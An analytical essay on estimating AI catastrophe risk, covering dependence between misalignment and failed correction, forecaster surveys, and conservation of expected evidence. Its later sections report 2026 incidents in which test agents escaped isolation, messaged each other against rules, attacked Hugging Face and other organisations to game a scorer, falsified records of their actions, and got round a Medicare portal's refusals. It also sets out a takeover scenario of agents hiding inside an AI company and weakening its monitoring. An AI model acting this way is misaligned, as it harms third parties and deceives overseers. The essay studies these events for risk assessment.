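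In conversation with Harms, the blogger clarified several stages and conceded that today's AIs may be less friendly than they look. He wrote that they are "not agentic", meaning that they do little to pursue aims of their own. That removes some of the evidence for stage 2, since good behaviour from a system that hardly acts is weak evidence of how a more active system would behave. He repeated the answer on double-counting that he had given in advance.

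The blogger's total depends heavily on whether each figure assumes that the earlier stages have failed. If stage 4 works only a third of the time, as in Harms's calculation, the chance of catastrophe rises from 2.6 to 4.3 percent. If we also cut stage 3 from 70 to 50 percent, an invented figure, to allow for the failure of present methods, the chance rises to 7.2 percent. That is nearly three times the blogger's estimate, even though he would still expect alignment to succeed 85 percent of the time.

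## Whether the two premises are independent

Bentham's Bulldog would not need conditional probabilities if his stages were independent, and the same is true of alignment failure and failed correction. The size of the error from ignoring the dependence depends on how strongly the two failures are correlated and how likely each one is on its own.

Suppose an estimator gives both failures the same chance. The table shows the chance that both happen if they are independent and if they always occur together.

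| Chance of each failure | Joint risk if independent | Joint risk if they always come together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 30% | 9% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 95% |

A hopeful estimator who wrongly assumes independence could be ten times too low. Someone who expects both failures can hardly go wrong.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The essay *multiple stage fallacy* presents Yudkowsky's complaint that anyone can make almost any event look improbable, even one that goes on to happen, by dividing it into enough stages. His example is Silver's 2 percent forecast for Donald Trump. Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* quotes Silver as later saying, "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake".

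Yudkowsky blames forecasters for conditioning too little, as Silver did, and for other habits that have little to do with dependence between the stages. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Forecasters also avoid extreme figures. The prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent for the last two stages together, which implied about 80 percent for one and 90 percent for the other. Those figures would have sounded overconfident to anyone trained to distrust confident forecasts. A motivated sceptic can then add as many stages as it takes to reach the conclusion they want.

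An estimator who conditions perfectly on alignment failure may still overlook routes or avoid extreme figures.

Yudkowsky advises people to stop using the method. As an especially bad example, he cited the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen at death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied in March 2016, in a post also titled *multiple stage fallacy*, that each of his figures already assumed success at every earlier step. For example, his estimate of the chance that the cryonics company goes bankrupt assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He also thought it fairly unlikely that reviving him would cost too much, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He admitted that it is hard to update far enough on the earlier successes, but pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many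 visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

Kaufman is right about the mathematics, but his business example relies on a conditional rate that can be measured, and nobody can count the worlds where a misaligned system got past its testers. A shop can count how many of the people who reached the checkout went on to pay, and that rate already reflects the fact that those people were keener than the average visitor.

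### Soares's numbers

Soares argues that the fallacy pulls estimates towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the claim is, when someone divides it into *n* steps and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5 percent, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he notes that Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, close to their geometric mean, and worries that the estimate comes mostly from the format.

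Carlsmith's total barely changed when he cut his six premises to three. If the number of steps determined the total, it should have risen about eightfold. But he deliberately kept his versions consistent, so a better test would use people who had seen only one of them.

Soares's figures for the three-premise version are 85 percent that advanced AI arrives by 2070, 95 percent that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and 95 percent that the unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. These multiply to about 77 percent. He suspected that he had fallen for the fallacy, so he also tried the six premises, choosing figures quickly and to the nearest 5 percent. Those figures, 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, multiply to about 69 percent. He took the drop as a sign that his figures were too low, and said his real probability was above 77 percent.

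Rounding alone could explain the drop. If 95 percent can stand for anything from 92.5 to 97.5, and the other figures are equally rough, the three-premise total could be from 71 to 83 percent and the six-premise total from 59 to 77 percent. These ranges overlap, so one consistent set of beliefs could have produced both answers.

He gives two reasons for raising his figures further, and the second risks double-counting. The first is that catastrophe could arrive by routes his premises exclude, such as a system that escapes before anyone decides to deploy it. The 77 percent doesn't include that risk, so adding it counts nothing twice. The second is that his conditional probabilities would probably rise on reflection, as he took account of whatever links the stages. But he defends his 95 percent for alignment largely by predicting that developers will blunder under pressure, and his 95 percent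 for the outcome partly by predicting that civilisation will waste its warnings. If general incompetence is the link, he has already used it for both numbers. Raising the second number is justified only if he had been picturing governments in general, and forgot that in these worlds the developers have already blundered.

Whether the two premises are independent makes little difference to his total. Raising the last figure from 95 percent to certainty would increase the total from 77 to 81 percent, and conditioning could not raise it above 85 percent, his probability that advanced AI arrives in time. Carlsmith's conditional figure of 20 percent could change far more.

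### Whether the facts are linked

Soares argues that we should expect the stages to be correlated. If the first one or two stages that somebody named in advance happen, an underlying force is probably pushing the future through the others too, so the probabilities of the later stages should be very high.

Carlsmith accepts this in general, but notes that some claims really are conjunctive, such as a forecast that you will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark on New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery. When a hidden force connects the stages, he would rather make it a premise. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, the forecaster should estimate the probability that he has that skill, and also allow for the chance that he wins without it.

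For AI, he doubts that the obvious candidates are connected. How easy alignment is seems to him "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense," with how well civilisation responds. The difficulty of controlling a trained system's goals is a fact about machine learning, and it doesn't affect how wisely legislators act. His best candidate for a link is epistemic. He raises the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff", meaning that Yudkowsky's general outlook is correct. If one of that outlook's gloomy predictions came true, we would have reason to take the others more seriously.

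Carlsmith may well be right that difficulty and response are unrelated, but M, the claim that someone builds and deploys a misaligned system, depends on how careful people are as well as on how hard alignment is. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 worlds. Hard and easy alignment are equally common, as are careful and careless societies, and neither difficulty nor carefulness affects the other. Correction fails 80 percent of the time in careless societies and 30 percent of the time in careful ones.

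| Alignment | Society | Worlds | Alignment fails (M) | Both fail (M and U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Careless | 250 | 200 | 160 |
| Hard | Careful | 250 | 100 | 30 |
| Easy | Careless | 250 | 75 | 60 |
| Easy | Careful | 250 | 10 | 3 |
| All | All | 1,000 | 385 | 253 |

Correction would fail in 55 percent of all worlds, but in 66 percent of the worlds where alignment has failed (253 of 385). An estimator who treated the premises as independent would therefore report a risk of 21 percent instead of 25. So the two premises can be linked even if Carlsmith's two facts are unrelated, because carelessness contributes to both failures.

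The table also shows that an alignment failure is stronger evidence of a careless society when alignment is easy. When alignment is easy but fails anyway, correction also fails in 63 of 85 cases, or 74 percent, compared with 63 percent when alignment is hard and fails. Careful people can fail at a hard problem, but people who fail at an easy one were probably careless. Worlds where alignment is easy and people still fail are therefore rather few, and unusually bad.

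### Three possible shared causes

Carlsmith lists factors that might affect several premises, including general civilisational incompetence and a fast or concentrated jump in AI ability. Deception by AI systems also belongs on the list.

The speed of AI progress is the strongest candidate for a shared cause. If capabilities rise quickly, developers have less time to learn from one system before they build the next, and governments have less time to react to any system that gets out. Soares adds that fast progress would remove most of the warnings. He thinks few systems will be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, because the value of thinking changes sharply with its quality. For example, he could do many things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith is less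 sure that abilities jump in this way. He points out that the first powered aircraft in 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the 1,600 or so miles needed to cross the Atlantic. But he was sympathetic enough to Soares's argument to consider changing his figure for premise 5, since a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage might not be far from one able to disempower everyone.

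Carlsmith expects developers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem. He also expects long delays before large-scale use, as happened with electricity and self-driving cars. For someone sure of that picture, or sure of the opposite, speed creates almost no dependence between the two premises. Most people are unsure, so for them the dependence is strong.

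Deception creates a narrower link, because it makes a failure harder to notice but doesn't affect whether governments can act once they know. In the example of the regulator who acts in 90 percent of cases, people were half as likely to notice faults that had fooled the testers, which cut the chance of correction from 72 to 36 percent. With a regulator who acts in 10 percent of cases, the chance would fall from 8 to 4 percent. So the more confident someone is that institutions will act, the more deception should lower their estimate of the chance of correction.

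Soares stresses institutional competence as the cause. He expects everyone to be fumbling in the period around the first dangerous systems, more like *Catch-22* than *Saving Private Ryan*. He calls the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot and bets that it won't even end risky virus research, which in his view only a handful of academics support, whereas AI would have enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith finds the example fairly compelling. But he imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before humanity stops it by turning off the whole internet. He thinks the world would then accept research bans, and nations might threaten to bomb large computing clusters.

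Soares agrees that this disaster might be enough to change people's minds, but he doesn't expect it to happen, because only an AI within a very narrow range of ability would cause it. On this case, then, the two men disagree more about how quickly AI will pass through that range than about whether institutions are competent. An undecided reader should look first at the evidence on speed.

Competence may also differ between the institutions involved. Developers decide whether to release a system, while the response may fall to regulators, courts, armies or rival companies. A company's recklessness is good evidence about the company but weaker evidence about a government that had no part in the decision. Treating civilisation as uniformly competent or incompetent probably overstates the link between the two premises.

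### What forecasters' numbers can show

If a shared outlook drives people's answers, those who worry most about alignment should also worry most about correction. The table lists estimates from the ten outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report who answered all three relevant questions, from most to least worried about alignment. The reviewers were meant to give each estimate assuming that the earlier premises were true.

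| Reviewer | 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Damage grows into disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
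| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

The median for premise 5 is 80 percent among the five who gave premise 3 at least 65 percent, and 30 percent among the other five. The pattern has exceptions, such as Wallace, who thought alignment fairly unlikely to be the obstacle but gave the next two premises 95 and 75 percent. We would expect such estimates from someone who was hopeful about alignment but alarmed by the thought of it failing.

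A writer on LessWrong correlated the reviewers' answers for every pair of the six premises, after converting them to log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0 and 100 percent. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each were independently as likely to be negative as positive, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4 percent of the time. The writer's explanation is that people apply the same general rules of thumb to different premises. For example, someone who thinks change tends to come in sudden jumps will expect alignment methods to break suddenly and AI to overpower humanity suddenly.

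The same writer warns readers to put almost no trust in the 0.4 percent. The 15 correlations use the same few people's answers, so they aren't independent trials. The writer also left out one reviewer and filled in five of Soares's six figures by splitting his two combined answers evenly, which guarantees that he counts as a pessimist on all five of those premises. The writer admits that the calculation might not have appeared in the post if it had come out differently. Extreme answers also have a large effect on a log-odds scale. For the ten reviewers in the table, the correlation between premises 3 and 5 is about 0.9, but it drops to about 0.7 without Thorstad.

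These correlations measure how forecasters' answers vary together, not whether the two failures are linked. Suppose two forecasters both think alignment failure and failed correction are unrelated, but one gives each an 80 percent chance and the other gives each 20 percent. Their answers correlate perfectly. If instead every forecaster accepted the running example's numbers, 0.30 and 0.68, their answers wouldn't vary, so there would be no correlation to measure, however strongly the two failures were linked.

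Disagreement among forecasters can still create a link for someone who doesn't know which of them is right. Suppose advanced AI arrives and a reader thinks Carlsmith and Soares equally likely to be correct. Carlsmith's short version gives 35 percent for something close to alignment failure and 20 percent for the catastrophe that follows, and Soares gives 95 percent for each. Averaging their estimates for each premise gives 65 and 57.5 percent, which multiply to 37 percent. But Soares considers an alignment failure much more likely than Carlsmith does, so a failure should raise the reader's confidence in Soares from 50 to 73 percent. The chance of catastrophe after such a failure is then 75 percent, and the joint risk is 49 percent. This is the link Carlsmith had in mind. The LessWrong writer compares it to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer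 on three successive days. The trader has learned nothing about Boeing, but should hesitate to bet against the market on it.

The reader's calculation assumes that each outlook's views on alignment and on the response are right or wrong together. If Soares could just as easily be right about alignment and wrong about the response, the 37 percent would be correct. Forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong records at forecasting shorter-term events, suggest that the two views don't have to go together. The company Good Judgment asked a group of them about the same six premises, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The forecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

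| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced systems become possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Damage grows into disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

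The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about alignment but far less worried about what follows, so they aren't uniformly pessimistic. Multiplying premises 4 and 5 gives a 26 percent chance that dangerous systems go on to disempower humanity on his estimates, and about 1 percent on theirs. They may have conditioned too little, or they may think society handles failures well even though it is bad at preventing them. We can't tell which from the medians alone.

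The medians from Good Judgment's forecasters multiply to about 0.2 percent, but their overall forecast is 1 percent. Weak conditioning would produce that gap, but multiplying medians can also produce it when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters give two premises 10 and 90 percent, 90 and 10 percent, and 10 and 10 percent. The median for each premise is 10 percent, and these multiply to 1 percent, but the forecasters' own totals are 9, 9 and 1 percent, with a median of 9. Checking for a mistake would require comparing each forecaster's product with that forecaster's direct answer, and Good Judgment's survey did ask them to make this comparison.

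*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. This is consistent with broad outlooks driving the estimates, though a participant who commented on Carlsmith's post recalled barely any arguing in their subgroup. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests more specific disagreements. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were about alignment and alignment research, while those that mattered most to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. News that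 alignment had failed might therefore change the worried group's forecasts far more than the sceptics'.

### Starting from survival

Eli Lifland, one of the reviewers, thinks that conditioning more carefully won't be enough because Carlsmith approaches the question from the wrong direction. Just as players of strategy board games look for win conditions, positions from which they are fairly confident of winning, Lifland would ask how humanity could reach a position where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. In one such position, the leading developers have agreed to slow down, trustworthy AI systems police dangerous ones, and researchers have done much more alignment work.

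He gives two reasons why asking how to avoid catastrophe leads to low estimates. First, it encourages people to picture one system or set of systems and ask whether it would disempower humanity, when safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that would. Second, if that is hard to achieve, some premises deserve very high probabilities, which feel overconfident. His own six probabilities multiply to 30 percent, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 percent.

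Carlsmith agreed that his report could have stressed the need to reach a state where nobody deploys these systems. But he thought estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too many other issues, including misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that other risks were out of scope, but answered that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations are stable enough to prevent them.

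Lifland's point about the number of developers applies to both premises. Each additional developer is another chance for alignment to fail and another organisation that has to be stopped afterwards. An estimator who pictures a single company will underestimate both probabilities, even without making any mistake about conditioning.

Soares makes a similar objection with arithmetic. He imagines someone who thinks humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Cautious-sounding probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith used the same method to reach a small chance of catastrophe. He replied that Soares's result depends on humanity needing all three conditions, which is surely not certain. In some scenarios humanity survives with less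 than 20 years' notice, and a mediocre research community might manage an easy version of the problem.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite mistake. Someone who lists six independent ways a catastrophe could happen and gives each a modest-looking 50 percent will conclude that it is 98 percent likely. Listing many routes to disaster is no more reliable than listing many steps towards it, because in both cases the estimator has to judge how the items affect one another.

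Both methods can also be right. If the estimator conditions each step on the earlier ones and includes every route, the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100 percent. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5 percent for catastrophe and the 22.5 percent for survival would have accounted for only 27.5 percent of the probability. The missing 72.5 percent would have to come from ways of surviving without all three of Soares's conditions, from catastrophes outside Carlsmith's six premises, or from conditional probabilities that were set too low.

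## What the AI incidents of 2026 say about each premise

The forecasters in those surveys had to imagine how developers and governments would respond to a serious AI failure. In 2026 there were some real responses to examine, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into several organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. These incidents are evidence about how likely alignment failure and failed correction would be with stronger systems. They are not themselves the failures in a risk estimate, because none of these agents could have disempowered humanity. A single incident can be bad news about alignment and good news about correction.

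### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, using isolated machines and without the full safeguards it uses for its products. Agents driven mainly by an unreleased research model escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were exchanging messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

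Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, which ran over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to pick out suspicious activity, had flagged the intrusion that week. Staff did not know whose model they were dealing with when they closed the gap, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement.

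OpenAI took longer to detect the agents. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they spent the following week breaking into the company's own research network. A security alert led staff to them on 19 July, and staff linked them to the Hugging Face incident the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

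Warning signs had appeared earlier. An agent left its first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but they decided that the test could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation, made repairs and restarted the tests. The investigation's leaders didn't know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

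The incident should raise P(M). Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on. One stopped to consider whether it should harm a real company, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded similar rule-breaking. Staff let the tests continue despite the warnings.

Two facts limit the increase. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the plan "clearly unethical". OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, though the company measured this itself, on a test it designed after the event.

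The evidence about correction is more encouraging. Hugging Face caught a large attack by AI agents within days, using its own AI tools and without help from the developer. This should lower P(U|M), but only slightly, because a less prepared victim would have lost more time. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

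### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day it had found six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The models mostly took the real organisations for part of the exercise.

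Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, contacted the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, kept attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model, the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident.

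The mistaken briefing makes these incidents weaker evidence of bad goals than the attack on Hugging Face. But they still count toward P(M) even if we call them operational, because carelessness can also lead to M. The evidence of the newest model's restraint is a single run, so it should lower P(M) very little.

The incidents are mostly bad news for correction. The break-ins went unnoticed for roughly three months, and Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI had disclosed something similar. Two details are encouraging. Anthropic began its search two days after that disclosure, so one company's openness can help uncover another's failures. And when Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, though 15 real systems had already run it.

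### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a research question about medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site kept refusing the agent access and that the agent found a way round. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

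This incident was small, but it is useful evidence about alignment because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. In the other two incidents, the agents were taking hacking tests, so a critic could say that they had only applied their instructions to the wrong target. However, this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model, so the incident doesn't show how often OpenAI's products would do the same.

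The response was slow at almost every step. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that followed the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the email the next afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the fault. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and promised to find out why the government's own systems had missed the break-in.

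| Incident | Time until the developer noticed | Time until the public knew | Did the victims notice? | Effect on P(M) | Effect on P(U\|M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 5 days | Yes | Raises it | Lowers it a little |
| Anthropic's tests | About 3 months | About 3 months | No, in the two cases where we know | Raises it a little | Raises it |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | 97 days | No | Raises it | Raises it |

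Hugging Face was therefore the only one of four victims known to have detected its intruder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victims notice a break-in 60 percent of the time if society would correct a misaligned system and 40 percent of the time if it wouldn't, and that P(U|M) starts at 50 percent. Hugging Face's detection lowers it to 40 percent. Including the other three victims raises it to 69 percent. An optimist who mentions only Hugging Face is picking the best case. But the calculation probably overstates the pessimist's case by treating all four as equally informative, since a small intrusion into a statistics portal is easier to miss than an attack by 700 agents, and less important to catch.

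### What companies and governments did next

OpenAI locked away the research model behind the July attack. It paused reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports, in a machine-written summary, that Anthropic temporarily halted training and made organisational changes. According to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters, OpenAI in September shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

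These steps all come before release, so they mainly bear on P(M). The companies spent time and money on them, which makes them better evidence than a promise. The White House accord of 29 September is closer to a promise. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

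Laws would do more for correction. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. It intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

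An estimator can count the acceptance of the recommendations as an observation, but it is still a prediction that companies will report their failures promptly under a law that hasn't passed yet. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation under the present law because nobody had formally reported a crime. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

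OpenAI's response to its incidents bears on W, the hope that early warnings appear and people act on them. OpenAI had warnings in May and June but let its tests continue. It paused training only after its agents had attacked another company and that company had disclosed the attack. The evidence so far suggests that people respond to failures outsiders can see, but often don't act on internal warnings. That should make an estimator more hopeful about worlds where failures are visible, but change little about worlds where the system hides them.

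### A company correcting its own model

OpenAI corrected a misaligned system when it stopped the runs and locked the model away, but that is weak evidence about whether society could correct a system that was trying to avoid correction.

OpenAI owned the model and controlled the computers it ran on, whereas a misaligned system that had copied itself onto other people's machines would have no single owner who could switch it off. Such a system would also be hiding, and these agents mostly weren't. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified some records of their own actions in over 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied, but they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the falsifications the investigators found were obvious tests.

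The likelihood ratio shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose that when a model is caught attacking another company, the company responsible for it would shut it down 95 percent of the time in worlds where society could also correct a hidden system, and 90 percent of the time in worlds where society couldn't. These numbers are invented, but the two should be close, because almost any company would act once everybody knew. The ratio is 90/95, or about 0.95, which would lower P(U|M) from 50 percent to a little under 49 percent.

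Hugging Face's success deserves more weight, because the company had no control over the model and didn't know where it came from. But it too caught a system that wasn't trying to hide from people. An estimator can test how much this matters by imagining the same attack from agents that tried to avoid being caught, and asking how much of the confidence would remain.

### The optimistic and pessimistic readings

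Anthropic ends its account with "cautious optimism" that tighter controls on testing and continued work on alignment can overcome this type of risk. Its reasons are that it found the problem itself, that the models got out through an open connection rather than by an ingenious escape, and that the newest model stopped. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, is also hopeful. In a statement that OpenAI (2026) published with its first disclosure, he argues that safety will come from openness and from "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Anthropic's optimism mostly concerns alignment and Delangue's mostly concerns correction, so accepting both isn't in itself double-counting. Anthropic and Hugging Face also each have a stake in what is being judged.

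Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, gives the pessimistic reading in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. She compares the attack with the publicly known cases of six months before, in which single agents edited a test or looked up an answer, and feels that it is more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. She argues that one more jump of that size in cooperation, ambition and deceit might lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which she expects them to be capable of within about six months. Such agents could recruit later models and weaken the company's monitoring while staff handed over more of the work. She concedes that the July agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, but thinks they easily could have. She isn't sure there will be another warning this clear, because future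 agents may hide their actions better and companies may play down what they find.

In Cotra's argument, the jump in severity raises P(M) and the prospect of hidden operations raises P(U|M). This is legitimate if the estimator hasn't already assumed that misaligned systems will hide. The argument's weakest step is the extrapolation, which rests on one comparison between the July attack and earlier cases. A commenter under her post offers a milder explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish their task and hid information because it helped. If so, better-designed tasks might remove much of the behaviour. OpenAI's account partly supports the commenter. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

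The independent evidence can't settle which reading is right, especially about correction. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the warnings of May and June and the days when OpenAI noticed. The agreed scope also left out how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned remedies would be effective, so what we know about those comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants broader investigations, including of whether agents tried to deceive people, which training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's countermeasures address the cause.

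### Conservation of expected evidence

Cotra treats a visible failure as bad news, while others treat it as good news because it alerts the world. Either view can be reasonable, but neither side can reasonably claim that its risk estimate would have moved in the same direction whatever happened.

Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* introduces the principle with a complaint made in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote that judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also took a good life as proof, since witches pretend to be virtuous. They likewise concluded that the accused was guilty whether or not she was afraid in prison. Because the judges would have reached the same verdict either way, none of these observations was evidence of anything.

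The principle follows from the chain rule. Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that may or may not occur. Every world where H is true either contains E or doesn't, so:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

The right-hand side averages the two credences an estimator might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, and it must equal the credence held now. If E would raise the probability of H, its absence must lower it. The two changes can differ in size. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction balances a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

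In an invented example, suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 0.20, and that people see serious AI failures beforehand with probability 0.7 if catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if it isn't. The overall chance of seeing failures is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.62.

If people see failures, the risk becomes 0.14 / 0.62 = 0.226. If they don't, it becomes 0.06 / 0.38 = 0.158. The weighted average is 0.62 × 0.226 + 0.38 × 0.158 = 0.20, which is the original figure.

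The rise from 0.20 to 0.226 is small for such alarming news because visible failures are common in both kinds of world. The likelihood ratio is only 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17.

Splitting the same 1,000 worlds by premise shows how one observation can push the two factors in opposite directions. Suppose alignment fails in 400 worlds, and correction would also fail in 200 of those. People see early failures in 70 percent of the worlds where both fail, 90 percent of those where only alignment fails, and 50 percent of those where alignment doesn't fail.

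| Worlds in which... | People see failures | People see none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| alignment and correction both fail | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| alignment fails but correction works | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| alignment doesn't fail | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| All worlds | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

Before any evidence comes in, P(M) is 0.40 and P(U|M) is 0.50. If people see failures, P(M) rises to 320 / 620, or 0.52, and P(U|M) falls to 140 / 320, or 0.44. Later systems are then more likely to be misaligned, but their misalignment is also more likely to be of a kind people can notice. If nobody sees failures, P(M) falls to 0.21 and P(U|M) rises to 0.75. Misalignment is then less likely, but any that exists is probably hidden.

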